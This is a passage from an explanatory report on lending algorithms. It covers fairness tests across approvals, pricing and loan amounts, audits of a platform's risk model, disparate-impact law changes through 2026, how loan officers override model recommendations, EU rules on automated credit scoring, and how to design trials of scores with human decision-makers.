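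More direct evidence that fewer options can improve decisions comes from a computer game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds, trying to stop a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, and the fire could then spread from the others.

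An AI system trained on the game gave every burning square a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for the best move. The player could choose only squares whose scores were within a set gap of the best score. With a gap of 0, she had to take the AI's first choice, and with a gap of 1, she could choose any burning square. The researchers added a little randomness to the scores, which helped their method search efficiently for the best gap.

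The best gap was around 0.1. With it, players did about 30% better than those with a free choice, measured by the squares lost to fire. They also did 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from preventing moves that the AI rated badly, but the players' own choices also helped.

In the lending example, with the correct profits, D scores 1, B scores 0.96, rejection scores 0.45, A scores 0.09 and C scores 0. A gap of 0.1 would leave a loan officer to choose between B and D. That is sensible because she might know that the applicant could manage with $6,000 or will have more money in two years.

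If the lender used a 20% default risk for every offer, C would score 1, rejection would score 0.5, and everything else would score lower. The officer would then have only C to choose from, even if she suspected that the higher rate would cause trouble. Narrowing the options this way helps only if the estimates are reasonably good.

So the experiment does little to justify a fixed choice between approve and reject. At each step, the AI chose a new shortlist from all the burning squares, while an approve-or-reject rule uses the same two options for everyone. The game also had one clear objective and gave quick results, but a lender may wait years to see a default and has to weigh profit against harm to borrowers. Straitouri and colleagues describe it as a toy game, question whether the result would generalise, and say that using the method for high-stakes decisions would require accounting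 for safety and fairness.

### When approve or reject is enough

Some lenders have only one offer. A charity's emergency fund might lend everyone $500 without interest for six months, under rules that forbid any other terms. The fund may only need to predict whether each applicant will repay that loan, although its trustees could still ask whether $500 is the right amount.

A lender with more freedom can check whether another offer could plausibly change its decision. If an applicant's default risk on A is 3%, A earns $1,245 on average. B earns at most $900, even if she is certain to repay, so the lender doesn't need to estimate her risk on B. An applicant with a 60% risk on A would need a risk below 17.6% on B for B to make money, and a smaller loan is unlikely to lower the risk that much. Our applicant, at 20% on A, needs a drop of only 2.4 percentage points.

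This check suggests looking for smaller or longer loans mainly for people who just miss the cut-off. It should also include larger loans for safe customers, since these produced about half of the gain that Einav and colleagues found.

The extra profit may also be too small to justify the work. If 500 applicants a year just miss the cut-off and half of them would accept B, the lender would earn about $72,000 a year from offering it. That might not cover the cost of testing the offer, changing the software and training staff. The $72,000 doesn't include what a loan would be worth to those 250 people, so a lender that cares about them would accept a lower return.

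When nobody knows how other terms would affect repayment, choosing between two options is safer than guessing among four. C showed this, because a confident mistake there was worse than rejection. But the lender should record what people asked for and what staff offered them. Otherwise it will never have the data to add a better offer.

Approve-or-reject can also work as the first stage of a longer process. The lender uses the model to decide whether to make the loan the applicant asked for, and sends applicants rejected near the cut-off to a loan officer who can consider B or D. The lender then needs to check how often those officers make another offer, because if they almost never do, a rejection at the first stage is effectively final.

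## Check fairness in prices and amounts as well as approvals

A lender that chooses among several offers can approve two applicants and still treat one of them worse, by charging her more or lending her less. The best-known fairness tests miss this because they compare only approvals.

### Two tests of approvals

The simplest test, which researchers call statistical parity, is whether a lender approves the same share of applicants from each group. But one group may include more people who can't repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) therefore proposed equality of opportunity, the standard from the first section that gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in each group. The paper used US credit scores as an example. The scores predicted repayment differently in different racial groups, so a lender needed a separate cut-off for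 each group to meet the standard. The lender in the example could only lend or refuse.

Suppose two equally risky groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. A lender approves 600 people from each group, including 540 who would repay. Each borrower gets $10,000 for three years, but the lender charges group A 12% interest and group B 16%. Assume the higher rate causes no extra defaults.

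| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Interest rate | 12% | 16% |
| Monthly payment | $332.14 | $351.57 |
| Total interest if the borrower repays | $1,957 | $2,657 |

The lender passes both tests. Yet each person in group B who repays has paid about $700 more than someone in group A for the same loan, or nearly $378,000 across all 540 of them. The lender would also pass if it charged everyone 12% but lent $10,000 to people in group A and $5,000 to people in group B.

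### Six tests of the same mortgages

Even when looking only at approvals, whether lending appears fair depends on the definition of fairness used. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) applied six definitions to 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023. The researchers also had repayment records for 39.3 million loans, and counted a borrower as defaulting if she fell 90 days behind within two years.

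| Test | What it compares | Black applicants compared with White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates | More denials |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among borrowers | More defaults |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among people who barely got a loan | More defaults, which suggests a slightly lower bar |
| Equalized odds | Decisions about people who repaid, and about people who defaulted | More denials among people who repaid, little difference among people who defaulted |
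| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates among applicants with similar finances | More denials, but the size of the gap varies widely |
| Representativeness | Each group's share of approvals and its share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly more approvals than predicted risk would suggest |

Equality of opportunity, which is part of equalized odds, is hard to measure because of selective labels. Elzayn and colleagues addressed this by finding people who had applied to more than one lender. If one lender denied a woman and another gave her a mortgage, her payments show whether the first lender turned away someone who would repay.

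The records don't identify applicants, so the researchers looked for nearly identical applications. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property, so if two matched applications had both become loans, they must have come from different people. Using this check, the researchers estimate that more than 92% of their matches were applications from the same person.

Among people who repaid, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than White applicants to have had all their applications approved. Among people who defaulted, about 15% of each group had had all their applications approved. These figures exclude anyone whom every lender rejected.

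People with one approval and one denial were presumably close to the cut-off. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, which suggests that lenders held Black applicants to a slightly lower standard. Lenders also denied more Black applicants who went on to repay. These findings are compatible because lenders can't tell exactly who will repay, so if more people in one group look risky, a single cut-off will also reject more of that group's reliable borrowers. Elzayn and colleagues show that a lender deciding purely on default risk would generally fail equality of opportunity.

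But such a lender would pass the marginal outcome test, which the actual lenders failed. Possible reasons are that their models underestimated Black applicants' risk, that some programs aimed to approve more minority borrowers, and that lenders cared about profit as well as default.

Comparing people with "similar finances" also requires deciding which facts to hold equal. The gap in denials varied by a factor of more than six depending on that choice and on the statistical model. It shrank when the researchers took the property's county into account. But refusing a mortgage because of the neighborhood is generally redlining, which is illegal, so treating location as a legitimate difference between applicants could hide the discrimination researchers are trying to find.

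### Why default rates can mislead

Elzayn and colleagues looked for people near the cut-off because average default rates can give the wrong answer. One group of borrowers can default less than another even when the lender holds both to the same standard, for example by approving everyone whose default risk is below 10% and estimating that risk perfectly.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 2% risk | 50 | 0 |
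| Applicants with a 5% risk | 0 | 50 |
| Applicants with an 8% risk | 50 | 50 |
| Default rate under the same 10% cut-off | 5% | 6.5% |
| Default rate if group D faces a 6% cut-off instead | 5% | 5% |

When a lender applies the same rule to every group, group D defaults more because its applicants are riskier on average. If the lender secretly holds group D to a stricter rule, the default rates become equal. Someone who compared only default rates would therefore suspect the fair lender and clear the unfair one.

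Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A group's default rate is an average over everyone the lender approved, including people far from the cut-off, so it is weak evidence of where the cut-off was.

### An audit based on profits

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed decades earlier. If a lender sets interest rates accurately, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay makes up for their extra defaults. Loans to different groups should then be about equally profitable, even if some groups default more. If one group's loans are consistently more profitable, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its risk.

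Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to 100 men and 100 women, all at 20% interest. Ten men default and pay nothing, so the lender gets 90 × $1,200 = $108,000 back from the men and earns 8%. Only five women default and pay nothing, so it gets 95 × $1,200 = $114,000 back from the women and earns 14%. Men and women paid the same rate, but the lender could have charged women about 13.7% and still earned 8% on their loans.

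The audit covered 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through a large US online platform, where software approves and prices every loan. Coots and colleagues had all the data that the platform's model used to estimate risk. They measured profit as the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which a group's repayments are worth what the lender paid out.

US lenders generally can't ask about race or gender on non-mortgage loans, so the platform had estimated both. It estimated race from surnames and addresses, using a standard method, and gender from first names. A borrower with a 70% probability of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower. Assigning each person to her most likely group instead gave similar results. The platform had no estimate of race for about 15% of borrowers or of gender for 17%. Other research suggests that such estimates can make racial gaps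 look smaller than they are.

| Borrowers | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

The returns suggest that the platform charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. Comparing only the interest rates would have been misleading, because women and men paid almost the same, which looks fair, and Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than White borrowers, which looks like a penalty.

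The platform's return targets don't explain the lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so it might deliberately accept a lower return from a safer group. But Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest target returns, and the lender lost a larger share of its principal on their loans. Their loans should therefore have earned slightly more than other people's.

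Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. In the platform's data from 2021 to 2023, fewer than 15% of approved applicants took the loan. Coots and colleagues estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan she first requested. The gaps between groups stayed about the same, so shopping around probably doesn't explain them.

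### How leaving out race and gender led to the wrong prices

The most likely explanation is that the platform's risk estimates were wrong for some groups. The platform wouldn't share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same facts, without race or gender. It was well calibrated for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

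The platform's interest rates suggest the same errors. Among people who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. If the platform had judged risk correctly, people paying the same rate should have defaulted about equally often.

A model can make such errors even if its builders were careful. Two people may have the same income and credit history, but only one may have relatives who could help her through a few months without work. If such differences are more common between groups than within them, a model that uses only income and credit history will misjudge some groups. Coots and colleagues offer this as one possible cause among many.

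Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration for every group but hardly changed overall accuracy. The chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer rose only from 66.5% to 66.7%. A lender that checked only this measure would have seen almost no sign of the calibration problem.

The researchers also simulated how approvals and prices would change if the platform used the corrected model.

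| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | +1 point | Little change |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

A Black borrower with this group's average loan ($8,668 at 20.2%) would pay about $130 more in interest over three years because of the increase. Women would benefit mainly from more approvals.

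This would not obviously be fairer. The lender should use the corrected model if fairness means charging equally risky people the same price, but keep the old one if it means ignoring race and gender. US law already forbids the lender from using race and gender to set prices. The correction would also make credit scarcer and more expensive for Black applicants, so someone who thinks lenders should help reduce existing inequality might welcome the platform's error.

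### What the profit test can't detect

Coots and colleagues stress that their audit covers only pricing. They give the example of a lender that rejects some minority applicants at random and offers everyone else fair terms. If it rejected half of all qualified Black applicants this way, the other half would still be about as profitable as White borrowers, so the lender would pass the audit.

The test can also miss unfair amounts, because the internal rate of return doesn't depend on the size of a loan. A lender that earns 8% on both $10,000 loans to men and $5,000 loans to equally qualified women would pass the test. Like tests of approvals, the profit test also can't show whether the terms themselves are acceptable.

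### Mortgage prices and Apple Card limits

An influential mortgage study, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), found the opposite racial pattern in prices. Robert Bartlett, who also worked on the platform audit, wrote it with Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. Part of the study used mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. These companies take over the risk of default for a fee based largely on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers have the same fee, differences in default risk can't justify charging one of them more.

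Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid higher rates than other comparable borrowers. Bartlett and his co-authors estimated that such differences, including those on federally insured mortgages, cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year. In an earlier draft, they found that online lenders didn't discriminate in approving mortgages but still charged minority borrowers more, so a test of approvals alone would have cleared those lenders.

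The two pricing studies disagree partly because they measure risk differently. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black mortgage borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers with the same credit score. On a guaranteed mortgage, that difference costs the lender little, so it can't explain a higher interest rate. On the online platform's loans, extra defaults directly reduced the return, and Coots and colleagues counted them. The studies also cover different markets, mortgages and unsecured personal loans. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that either result applies to its own customers.

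In 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had approved them both, so comparing only approvals would have missed the difference he described.

New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Among nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. The department explained that spouses who share money can still have very different credit histories, for instance if one is only an authorized user on the other's accounts. But it criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

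This is consistent with what Coots and colleagues found about women. If a model ignores gender, men and women with identical files will get identical terms, so comparing similar files will show no disparity. The model may still overestimate women's risk, but detecting this requires data on who repaid.

### How a disparate-impact case works

US law has traditionally recognized two kinds of discrimination in lending: disparate treatment, which means intentionally basing a decision on race, sex or another protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Courts have judged disparate-impact claims in stages, with the burden of proof passing between the two sides.

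Suppose a lender charges more to people who don't compare offers, and Black applicants end up paying more than equally risky White applicants. To bring a claim, the Black applicants would first have to identify this pricing rule and show that it produces a statistically significant gap in prices.

The lender would then have to show that it needs the rule for a legitimate purpose. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only judging creditworthiness as a legitimate purpose for unequal lending outcomes. In 2008, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a lender's argument that "market forces" justified different terms for Black and White borrowers. So our lender couldn't defend its rule by saying these customers were willing to pay more. It might succeed if it could prove that people who don't compare offers default more often.

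Even then, the applicants could win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. For example, they might show that the lender could predict default just as well from past payments. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a three-part test of this kind for housing in 2013, as Financial Services Perspectives explains.

The same price gap can therefore be lawful for one lender and unlawful for another. The online platform also faces a legal dilemma, because leaving out race and gender may produce a disparate impact, but adding them to correct the error would be disparate treatment.

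### The law in December 2026

The federal rules for most consumer loans changed while researchers were still working out how to apply them to algorithms. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement. That November, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

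The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It removes the "effects test", Regulation B's version of disparate impact, and the CFPB now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The audit by Coots and colleagues predates the change, so its warning that such pricing gaps might break federal law doesn't reflect the current regulation.

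The rule also affects who applies. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that Regulation B used to forbid lenders from discouraging applicants, including by avoiding Black neighborhoods when advertising or opening branches. The amended version focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate. Another change stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for the special credit programs that the Act allows for disadvantaged groups.

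Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, arguing that the Act does allow disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB had no authority to remove them. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to block the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organizations filed the other suit on October 29.

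The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage borrowers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law, and the CFPB's rule doesn't change this. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its regulations on how to judge such claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that this wouldn't end the protection but could make it harder to enforce, because the courts alone would interpret it.

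State law may also apply. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to overturn it, arguing that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The online platform faces much the same dilemma, although a lender may sometimes be able to reduce a gap in a neutral way, such as by using another target variable or type of model.

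Other states have said they will keep enforcing existing protections. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, saying that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable.

| Type of credit | Disparate-impact claims in December 2026 |
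|---|---|
| Personal loans, car loans and credit cards | Not under the amended Regulation B, unless a court overturns it; state law may allow them |
| Mortgages | Still possible under the Fair Housing Act; state law may also allow them |

### A test for each kind of action

A lender may want to find unfair gaps even where the law doesn't require it to look. Many useful comparisons are between people with similar risk, so the lender should first check its risk estimates separately for each group. If the model overestimates women's risk, comparing men and women with the same score will hide the problem.

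The lender should also write down which differences it considers legitimate before it sees the results. Otherwise, staff could keep adding explanations until the gap disappeared. In the study by Elzayn and colleagues, the gap shrank when they added more facts about mortgage applicants.

| Action | What to compare between groups | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and help with applying | Who sees the offer, and who starts an application but doesn't finish | People who expected a refusal and never applied |
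| Approval or rejection | Approval rates at similar risk, and default rates among people just above the cut-off | Rejected people who would have repaid |
| Interest rate and fees | Prices at similar risk, and the lender's returns after defaults | Unfair rejections and unfairly small loans |
| Amount or credit limit | The share of the requested amount that the lender offers to people with similar risk and income; for cards, the limit itself | People who asked for less than they needed |
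| Repayment period | The periods available at similar risk, with both the monthly payment and the total cost | Borrowers who didn't know they could ask for another period |
| Down payment, collateral or co-signer | How often the lender demands each one at similar risk, and how many applicants then drop out | People who met the demand only by borrowing elsewhere |
| Counteroffer | How often people who just miss the cut-off get another offer, and on what terms | Declined counteroffers that the records show only as denials |
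| Request for information or referral | Who has to send more documents, how long they wait and how many give up | Informal help that staff give to some applicants |
| Later relief | Who gets easier payments among borrowers who are equally far behind, and who then recovers | Borrowers who never ask for help |

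## Test the model with the people who will use it

A lender can run many of these fairness comparisons on a model's recommendations before anyone uses them. But if loan officers can depart from the recommendations, applicants get the officers' decisions, and a model that passed the tests may still be part of an unfair process.

Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap. The narrowest frame for a machine-learning problem includes only the algorithm, which researchers judge by how well its outputs match the labels. A wider frame also includes the data, so researchers can look for bias in the labels or compare groups. Selbst and colleagues want the frame to include the people and institutions that use the output too. Their example is a court tool whose makers promise that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain cut-offs. A judge who follows only some of the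 tool's recommendations is in effect using different cut-offs, so the promise may no longer hold, and it may be worthless if she departs from the recommendations more often for some kinds of defendant.

### Equal recommendations, unequal approvals

Suppose a lending tool recommends approving 60% of applicants in each of two groups. Loan officers accept all of the recommended approvals but reverse some of the recommended rejections.

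| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool recommends approval | 600 | 600 |
| Tool recommends rejection | 400 | 400 |
| Rejections that officers reverse | 40 (10%) | 8 (2%) |
| Final approvals | 640 (64%) | 608 (60.8%) |

The tool treats the groups equally by this measure, but the final approval rates differ by 3.2 percentage points. If the officers also turned down 5% of the people the tool would approve in group B, that group's rate would drop to 57.8% and the gap would nearly double.

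The gap doesn't prove that the officers are biased. The online platform that Coots and colleagues audited probably overestimated women's risk, so an officer there who approved more women than men against the model's advice might have been correcting its error. The lender could check whether borrowers approved against the tool's advice repaid their loans, but group B has only eight such loans, which is far too few. Even if each of those borrowers had a 10% chance of defaulting, there would be a 43% chance that all eight repaid.

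### From the data to the outcome

Raji and colleagues describe a chain from a person's data to what eventually happens to them. The table applies it to the hypothetical applicant from the first section, whose 20% default risk was above the 17.6% cut-off.

| Step | In this example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Her credit history | It includes someone else's late payment |
| Score | A 20% risk of default | The estimate is wrong for people like her |
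| Risk category | "High risk" | The officer can't tell a 20% risk from a 60% one |
| Decision | The officer rejects her or offers $6,000 | The officer ignores the category, or treats it as an order |
| Outcome | She repays or defaults | The offer doesn't suit her |
| Policy | Officers must explain in writing any departure from the tool's advice | They follow bad advice to avoid the paperwork |

The organisation's policy determines which cases get a score, who sees it and what that person may do about it. Raji and colleagues argue that a score can improve outcomes only by changing someone's decision. Telling a loan officer that a borrower has an 80% risk of default doesn't help anyone unless the officer then does something useful. They therefore want evaluations to test both whether the tool changes decisions and whether those changes improve outcomes.

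A tool can fail at the decision step even if its designers chose a sensible target. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a large trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for helping jobseekers. The tool suggested the employment program with the largest estimated benefit for each person, which is close to the effect rule described earlier. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

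A good accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how a tool performs in use. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to its reported accuracy, the model had a better than 80% chance of giving a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. When outside researchers tested it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all patients.

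Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients on a ward have sepsis. The system would catch about 23 of them, miss 47, and produce about 157 false alarms, so only one alert in eight would be for a patient with sepsis. Raji and colleagues report that staff came to distrust the system and suffered from alert fatigue, paying less attention because there were so many warnings.

Part of this was an ordinary prediction failure, which a test on the hospital's own records could have caught before any nurse saw an alert. But that test wouldn't have shown how staff would respond to the false alarms. Other sepsis tools have done better. Some led to more treatment, and deaths fell after a hospital introduced another, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove the tool was the cause.

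### When loan officers improve on a model

One way to avoid unequal overrides is to forbid them. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, offers some support. Loans handled by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans handled by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. However, the experiment compared an algorithm with a human process. It didn't test what happens when people can correct an algorithm, which a lender needs to know when choosing a policy on overrides.

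Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used an online service whose model predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the limit to reflect their own knowledge. The other half could still depart from the recommendations without it. The slider increased departures by 18% compared with the other half.

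When suppliers had the slider, their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. The gains came from private companies with no public financial statements or social media accounts, on which the model presumably had little data. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk.

Where suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but gained more future orders. The model had been trained only to predict late payment, while the suppliers also wanted sales. An evaluation based on late payments alone would count these overrides as mistakes. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports that across their whole portfolios, suppliers with the slider had larger falls in credit risk and larger increases in orders.

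Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, also found that people and an algorithm together made better loan decisions than either did alone. Their field experiment varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

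Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, because they could see when the reasons contradicted each other. They wrongly rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. A lender that tracked only the number of overrides would have missed this improvement.

### Officers who change the terms

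Loan officers at one Chinese lender can change much more than whether a loan is approved. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. An AI model first recommended an amount, interest rate and repayment period. An officer then spoke to the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and set the final terms.

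| Average terms | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Repayment period | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent, but reduced it on about 43% of loans. Officers added more value when their notes mentioned things the model was unlikely to know, such as whether the applicant's family would help her. They added less when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues or were working at peak hours.

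In July 2024, the lender began explicitly judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, hometown ties and pressure to approve loans did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more. The value of an override can therefore depend on how the lender pays and evaluates its staff, and testing the model alone would not show this.

To estimate these profits, Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms, since nobody knows how they would have repaid. Miao Liu (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, calls this its most troubling assumption. Suppose the AI recommended 60,000 yuan, the officer lent 100,000, and the borrower defaulted because the loan was too large. The calculation would count her as defaulting on the smaller loan too, which would hide much of the officer's mistake. The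 earlier example made the same error by giving every offer the same 20% risk, and Liu suggests the same remedy of letting the risk vary with the terms.

The data also exclude everyone the officers rejected, because the lender may not keep those records. The company says officers rarely reject people the AI would approve. Liu wants to see the numbers, because without the rejections, an officer who turned away good customers would look better than she should.

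### How a score changed a committee's work

A score can also be useful without providing new information. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. A committee of loan officers and managers reviewed each application. Headquarters set the interest rate, but the committee could change the loan amount and repayment period, send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager.

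The trial covered 1,421 applications, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Computer-Generated Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia*. Researchers randomly varied whether the committee saw no score, saw the score at the start, or saw it only after making a provisional decision.

Without scores, committees rejected 0.3% of the applications they decided, partly because loan officers had already screened out weak applicants. But the committees changed the requested amount in 92% of approvals, by an average of $266, or 17% of the average request. Someone who studied only approvals and rejections would have had almost nothing to compare.

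Scores reduced the share of applications that committees couldn't decide from 11% to about 6%, which saved managers' time. When committees knew that a score was coming, three-quarters of the improvement happened before they saw it, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards. The score used only information that was already in the file, so it seems to have worked mainly by making committees use that information. Paravisini and Schoar can't tell exactly why, but members may have felt safer making a hard decision if they could later point to a score.

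Default rates didn't differ significantly between applications with and without scores. But the eight branches in the trial had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches outside it. The comparison between branches is weaker evidence because it wasn't randomized. It may still capture an effect that the comparison within branches missed, because by the fourth month committees had also begun deciding more of the cases without scores, perhaps using what they had learned from the cases with scores.

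### When a score counts as a decision in EU law

Whether people follow a score can also determine which laws apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions.

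The EU Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". It also worried that applicants would otherwise lose their right to information about how the score worked. Such scoring is lawful only under one of Article 22's exceptions, and the EU court let the German court decide whether national law provided one, according to the National Law Review.

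The same score could therefore be an automated decision at one bank and not at another. If a bank rejects 98% of applicants with low scores, the ruling probably applies, even if an employee signs every letter. If its officers approve a third of those applicants after reading their files, it is less clear whether the ruling applies. The court set no percentage, so a bank that wants to show that its officers make the decisions will need records of their overrides.

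A second case concerned what the applicant can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation given to her must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment of February 27, 2025, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, entitles her to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A list of the more than 20,000 variables that the Chinese lender's model uses would hardly give her such an explanation.

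The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for the loans it covers, giving a consumer the right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of her data, even if an officer took part. She can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from November 20, 2026.

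Even a fully automated lender will therefore need people to review some of its decisions. These reviews won't necessarily help applicants. *Second Opinions* studies LendingClub, which chose some borrowers at random for human checks. Those borrowers got significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The increases also predicted default even after accounting for the algorithm's own estimate, which suggests the reviewers had found real risks.

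The EU's AI Act classes most AI used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Among other requirements, a person must be able to override the system and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the start of these requirements from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

### How to run a trial

A lender can start by running the model without showing anyone the scores. This costs little, shows how often the model and the officers disagree, and could catch a basic prediction failure like the sepsis system's. To learn how officers will respond to the scores, the lender then has to show them to some officers and not others.

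The simplest design is to show the score for a random half of each officer's applications, but this can give the wrong estimate of what full use would do, because the score on one application can affect the officer's decision on another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people's responses can depend on how often they see a score. An officer who sees one only half the time might ignore it to keep her decisions consistent, then rely on it heavily once every file has one. She might also stop responding to the scores if the tool labels too many applicants as high risk or makes mistakes she notices.

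The lender can reduce this problem by assigning whole officers to different conditions. With 40 officers, it might use these four groups:

| Officers | What they see |
|---|---|
| 10 | No scores |
| 10 | Scores on a random half of applications |
| 10 | Scores on all applications from the start |
| 10 | Scores on all applications, but only after recording a provisional decision |

The difference between the first and third groups estimates the effect of full use. The second group shows whether partial use produces a different response, and the fourth shows how often a score changes an officer's mind.

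Assigning officers instead of applications makes the results less precise, because some officers are stricter than others. Suppose each officer handles 200 applications, the average approval rate is 60%, and officers' rates typically differ from that by about seven percentage points. A comparison between two groups of ten officers would have a margin of error of about seven points, so it could easily miss a gap of 3.2 points like the one in the first example. Doubling the applications per officer would reduce the margin only to 6.4 points, while doubling the number of officers would reduce it to 4.8. The lender can also improve precision by comparing each officer's decisions with her own from before the trial.

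For each application, the lender should record the following:

- the terms the applicant asked for
- the score, and whether and when the officer saw it
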